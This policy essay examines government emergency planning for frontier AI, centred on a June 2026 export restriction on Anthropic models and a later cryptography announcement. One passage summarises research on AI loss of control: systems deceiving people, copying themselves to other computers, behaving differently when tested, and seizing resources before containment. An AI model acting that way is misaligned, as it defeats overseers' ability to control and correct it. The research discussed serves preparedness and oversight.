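Ten days earlier, on 2 June, Trump had issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for powerful models. Developers could ask the government whether a new model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers of such models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval in advance.

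By 12 June the agencies had used a sixth of their time. Finishing the framework early might not have helped, because it was meant for models that companies had not yet released. The two sides had already done much of what the order envisaged. Anthropic says that it worked with the government and others to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also notified the government several times of the release date, and that nobody objected. Officials lacked a trigger and a set of steps for the period after a release, so the plan counts as missing, one of the five fates of a plan.

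Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed a dismissive attitude to the risks. He told Politico there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", PYMNTS reported. Khan was criticising a rival administration, but some evidence supports his view. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that in January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden order under which the Commerce Department would have collected developers' safety test results.

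### The nearest available power

Officials who wanted to act that Friday needed an existing power. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public consultation. A former government lawyer wrote in Just Security that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

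Lawyers disagreed about whether the power covered Fable. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, because export law covers technical information as well as goods. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The strongest objection is that people who use a model over the internet never receive it, because it stays on the company's servers. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover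 it.

Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether sanctions law would have been a better basis for the order, and concludes that no single body of law squarely supported it.

Because officials were using export law, they had to divide people by nationality, which had little to do with the fault in the filters. The restriction covered allied governments, many of which were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might have been needed to repair the filters. The department did not exempt those employees until 26 June, and then only for Mythos 5. Graham Allison's model of government predicts this kind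 of choice.

The choice may have been less hurried than it looks. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Trust had already suffered when Anthropic added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links with China. News reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. Semafor also reported that the White House was worried about Chinese access to the models, including attempts to copy them. If foreign access was the main concern, export law was a more natural tool. But Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, and a worldwide restriction was a very blunt way to tighten those blocks.

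### How much time a plan might have saved

Officials hardly needed a plan to act quickly. Anthropic had both models offline less than five hours after it received the letter. A plan could have helped most with bringing them back online, which took more than two weeks.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the decision was based on, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, whether it had asked the developer to fix the problem first, what would lead it to lift the restriction, and who would decide. An emergency planner would have wanted most of these questions answered in advance. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end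 of the restriction but said the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

Some of the delay would have happened anyway. Anthropic used the time to train a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. Government testers then examined the filter. With a plan, the company might have done this work while the model stayed on sale.

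The threshold test shows why milder options matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that withdrawing a model everywhere prevents 20 units of harm if a weakness is serious and causes 10 if it is not. Withdrawal is then justified only if the chance that the weakness is serious is above 10/(20 + 10), or about 33 per cent. Blocking only the requests that exploit the weakness might prevent 15 units and cause 1, so it is worth doing if the chance is above 1/16, or about 6 per cent. If both are possible, withdrawal is the better choice only if the chance is above 9/14, or about 64 per cent. Officials would say that they offered Anthropic an opportunity to fix the problem. The offer came with 90 minutes to go, according to the company, and there was no agreed way to judge how likely the weakness was to be serious.

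Anthropic is now drafting such a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes to score each newly found way round a model's safeguards on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could find it

Going by Anthropic's tests, the June weakness would score low on the first of these and probably on the second. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have argued about the same questions at one o'clock that Friday. The scale would not have settled who does the scoring, and Anthropic can hardly expect the government to trust the company's own scores.

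### The unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had requested this. They did not need to send a letter, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company the go-ahead for a general release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

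The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, close to their deadline, but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

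A confidential plan can guide the officials who have it, but a company that has not seen it cannot prepare to meet its requirements, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are following it or making exceptions. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, fears that a president could use secret criteria to reward friends and punish enemies. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

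Anthropic wants something similar. On 10 June, two days before the letter, Amodei called for the government to have power to block a model that independent testers found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. Members of Congress have introduced at least two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026.

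### Plans in China and the United States

In February 2025 China's government issued a new national emergency plan that covers AI incidents, the first full replacement since 2006. The country's cybersecurity standards committee has also issued a response guide for companies that provide generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity, following the scale that Chinese officials use for other emergencies, and divides the response into four phases: preparation, monitoring and warning, handling the incident, and review afterwards.

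This approach helps because a local official who has dealt with a flood or a chemical leak already knows the scale and the chain of command. It also gives companies a reason to decide in advance who will classify an incident. But the guide is advisory, and outsiders have little evidence of how either document works in practice. A scale designed for physical disasters may also suit AI poorly, because a stolen model can do no damage for months and then a great deal.

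The closest American equivalent is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes the draft update that CISA, the cybersecurity agency, issued in December 2024. Incidents range from level zero (white) to level five (black), which means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives. In a major incident, the FBI would lead the investigation and CISA would help the victims. Public consultation closed in February 2025, but Matthews still called the update a draft in November 2026.

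This plan could be useful if attackers used an AI model to shut down a power grid, since officials would do much the same work as in any large cyberattack. It would have been little use on 12 June, when nobody had attacked anything and officials were deciding whether to take a product off the market. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI systems to the government's existing incident-response playbooks. That recommendation also applies once an incident has happened, and leaves open what to do about a model that might cause one.

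### Reporting deadlines

The laws in Europe, California and New York that made safety frameworks compulsory also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| Rule | What happened | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model | 5 days |
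| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Companies that sign the European code must also send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The AI Act still requires developers that have not signed to report serious incidents without undue delay. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which co-ordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

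These deadlines are useful because companies hold most of the information about what their models do. They also force a company to decide in advance who is responsible for noticing an incident. But a deadline only gets a report to an office. Legislators did not specify what officials there should do, whether they may restrict the model, or whom they should tell next. On 11 September 2001, the first hijacking report stalled in this way at FAA headquarters.

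Most of the deadlines also start only after something has gone badly wrong. Under the European code, the deadline generally starts when a company learns that its model was, or probably was, involved in serious harm. California's definition is slightly broader and includes a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The weakness in Fable would probably not have counted under any of these rules, because nobody was hurt, nobody stole the model, and another company found the problem. A company with 15 days to report could also send its first message two weeks after a decision like that of 12 June.

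### Detection and escalation

Researchers had been proposing fuller plans for some time. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign government stealing a powerful model, and users getting round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They borrowed methods from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also have to prepare without knowing what form a threat will take. They had no real AI emergency to study, so they relied on scenarios and analogy. The third scenario was close to what officials feared in June 2026, although that fear concerned software attacks rather than biological weapons.

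A year later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues studied the first kind of emergency for RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They defined loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. Researchers had already seen early signs of the relevant abilities in AI systems, such as deceiving people and copying themselves to other computers, but experts did not agree on which signs should cause alarm. Most testing took place before release and was done largely by the developers, although a model may behave differently during testing.

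Somani and colleagues' most useful finding for planners was that companies' safety frameworks differed on when to raise the alarm, and that nobody had set a clear threshold at which an incident should start an emergency response. They recommended shared definitions, escalation procedures for companies to rehearse regularly, compulsory reporting and protected channels for whistleblowers. Eleven months after they published, Anthropic conceded that governments still had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on failures in a model's safeguards. The June case involved possible misuse by people, so it does not test Somani and colleagues' proposals for a model that acts on its own, but a similar threshold was missing.

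They could offer less on containment. Firewalls and other ordinary defences may not be enough, and they warned that containment could fail if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They asked developers to prepare rapid and flexible measures, and called for more research because nobody yet knows which measures would work. Companies can rehearse escalation now, but a containment plan written today would risk becoming a fantasy document, because the people writing it would be promising something they do not know how to do.

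### Agreements drafted in advance

The British think tank Chatham House observes that crises seldom produce new machinery of government. More often, officials use machinery that already exists, as they did on 12 June. Chatham House therefore wants governments to draft treaties, emergency powers and protocols now and keep them dormant until a crisis creates the political will to adopt them. The core of each agreement would be fixed beforehand, and officials would choose the remaining modules to suit the crisis. Existing institutions would enforce the agreements.

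Chatham House's main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had championed a complete draft for years before enough governments were willing to sign. Chatham House credits the draft with speeding up an agreement to protect the ozone layer, but HFCs do little damage to the ozone layer, and the agreement's benefit was to limit global warming. More importantly, there was no emergency in 2016. The example shows that a draft written in advance can be adopted once the politics change, which is a weaker claim than that governments will agree to one in a few days during an emergency.

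Better evidence comes from the drafts behind Britain's Coronavirus Act and Switzerland's emergency backstop for Credit Suisse, which let both governments legislate within days. But a single government controlled each decision, while a treaty needs rivals to agree, and in June 2026 the United States was cutting off its own allies.

Chatham House also wants national emergency powers that come into force automatically under pre-defined conditions, with oversight by courts and legislators. Such powers would have spared Lutnick the search for a legal basis and might have given Anthropic somewhere to appeal. Automatic activation is harder to defend, because it works only if people can see clearly that the condition has occurred. In June the two sides disagreed about whether the same Amazon report described a danger, and Anthropic's staff had failed for years to write measurable thresholds. A power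 that a named official may use after a named body of experts has reported would be slower but easier to operate. National AI safety institutes, which Chatham House wants to act as technical authorities in a crisis, could serve as that body.

### Dangers that will not wait

In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that June 2026 was an easy case. Defenders could use Mythos privately to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. The companies also kept the models on their own servers, so they could switch them off and on again.

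They expect later cases to be harder. If a model makes it much easier to design a biological weapon, governments will need vaccines, systems to detect outbreaks and stocks of protective equipment, all of which take years to prepare. The shortage of masks in 2020 shows how little officials can do once an emergency has begun. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cannot be recalled, and users can strip out the safeguards. They also expect that if chips become scarce once the armed forces depend on AI, officials will not be able to get back the ones that companies have already sold abroad.

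Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry about overreaction. They argue that when civilian agencies have no tests or procedures ready, security agencies will fill the gap, with a preference for secrecy and heavy restrictions. Officials will act on whatever danger happens to come to their attention, as they did after Jassy's call. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its next model may then decide it is safer not to tell anyone. That risk weakens any plan that relies on companies reporting their own problems, and reporting deadlines help only if the law covers the discovery.

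They recommend building up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests models. They want it to begin with voluntary reviews for hacking risks and to develop tests for open-source models before anyone needs them. They also want officials to prepare defences against biological attack separately, without waiting for a dangerous model to appear. Phillips-Robins advised the previous commerce secretary, and both authors support government review of models in some form, but their argument about lead times does not depend on that view. Stockpiling masks, for example, also prepares a country for a natural epidemic, even if no model ever helps anyone make a weapon.

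CAISI's part in the June episode gives some support to their main recommendation. Its researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, a few days of testing before the letter might have changed the decision, though officials who feared an attack over the weekend might not have waited for the results.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

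On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made their discoveries separately and had told the US government before the announcement. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

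Nobody had published an emergency plan for an AI system that breaks widely used cryptography, so officials and companies turned to a plan for a different threat, quantum computers. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break the main methods for agreeing on secret keys and signing messages. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to submit replacements, and in August 2024 it published the first three standards. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target for moving most federal systems to quantum-resistant cryptography.

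The companies said the new weaknesses do not affect these standards, and both brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

The plan was to replace the old algorithms on the assumption that they would one day become unsafe. It could be reused because the work hardly depended on the cause, and the quantum computer mattered mainly for the date. Whatever breaks the algorithms, a bank has to find every system that uses them, install new software, and check that it still works with everyone else's. Federal agencies had been listing such systems since 2022.

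Britain's influenza strategy had proved much less flexible, because its drugs and its assumptions about spread were specific to influenza. The quantum planners' remedy did not rely on a comparable assumption about the attacker, but it did depend on the replacement algorithms being different enough from the old ones to survive. Older public-key methods, which let strangers set up a secure connection, mostly rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of the related discrete logarithm problem. The main new standards rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Since the companies have not said which algorithms are weak, outsiders cannot yet check how well that difference protects the new ones.

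NIST had also prepared for failures that did not involve quantum computers. In 2022 researchers using ordinary computers broke two of the candidates it was considering, Rainbow and SIKE, the second in about an hour. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup for its main method of agreeing keys, which is based on lattices, because HQC relies on different mathematics. If AI finds a flaw in lattice methods as well, organisations could move to HQC, though those that have just switched would have to do much of the work again.

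The schedule was the part of the plan that did not transfer. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, gave a simple way to see what is at stake. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the years that an organisation needs to switch, and z the years until attackers can break the old methods. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them later, so the organisation has a problem whenever

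x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must protect records for 10 years, needs 5 years to switch, and expects the old methods to last 12. The last records it sends under the old system will be exposed for 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 years. If a discovery means the old methods will last only 6 years, the exposure rises to 9 years. Switching in 2 years instead of 5 reduces it to 6, but cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded.

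Large technology companies can probably meet a 2027 deadline, because they control their own software and many of them had already started. Hospitals, local governments and factories often use equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates, and they had been working towards dates in the 2030s. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the announcement. Its owners use one of the older methods to prove that they own their coins, and no central authority can order them to change.
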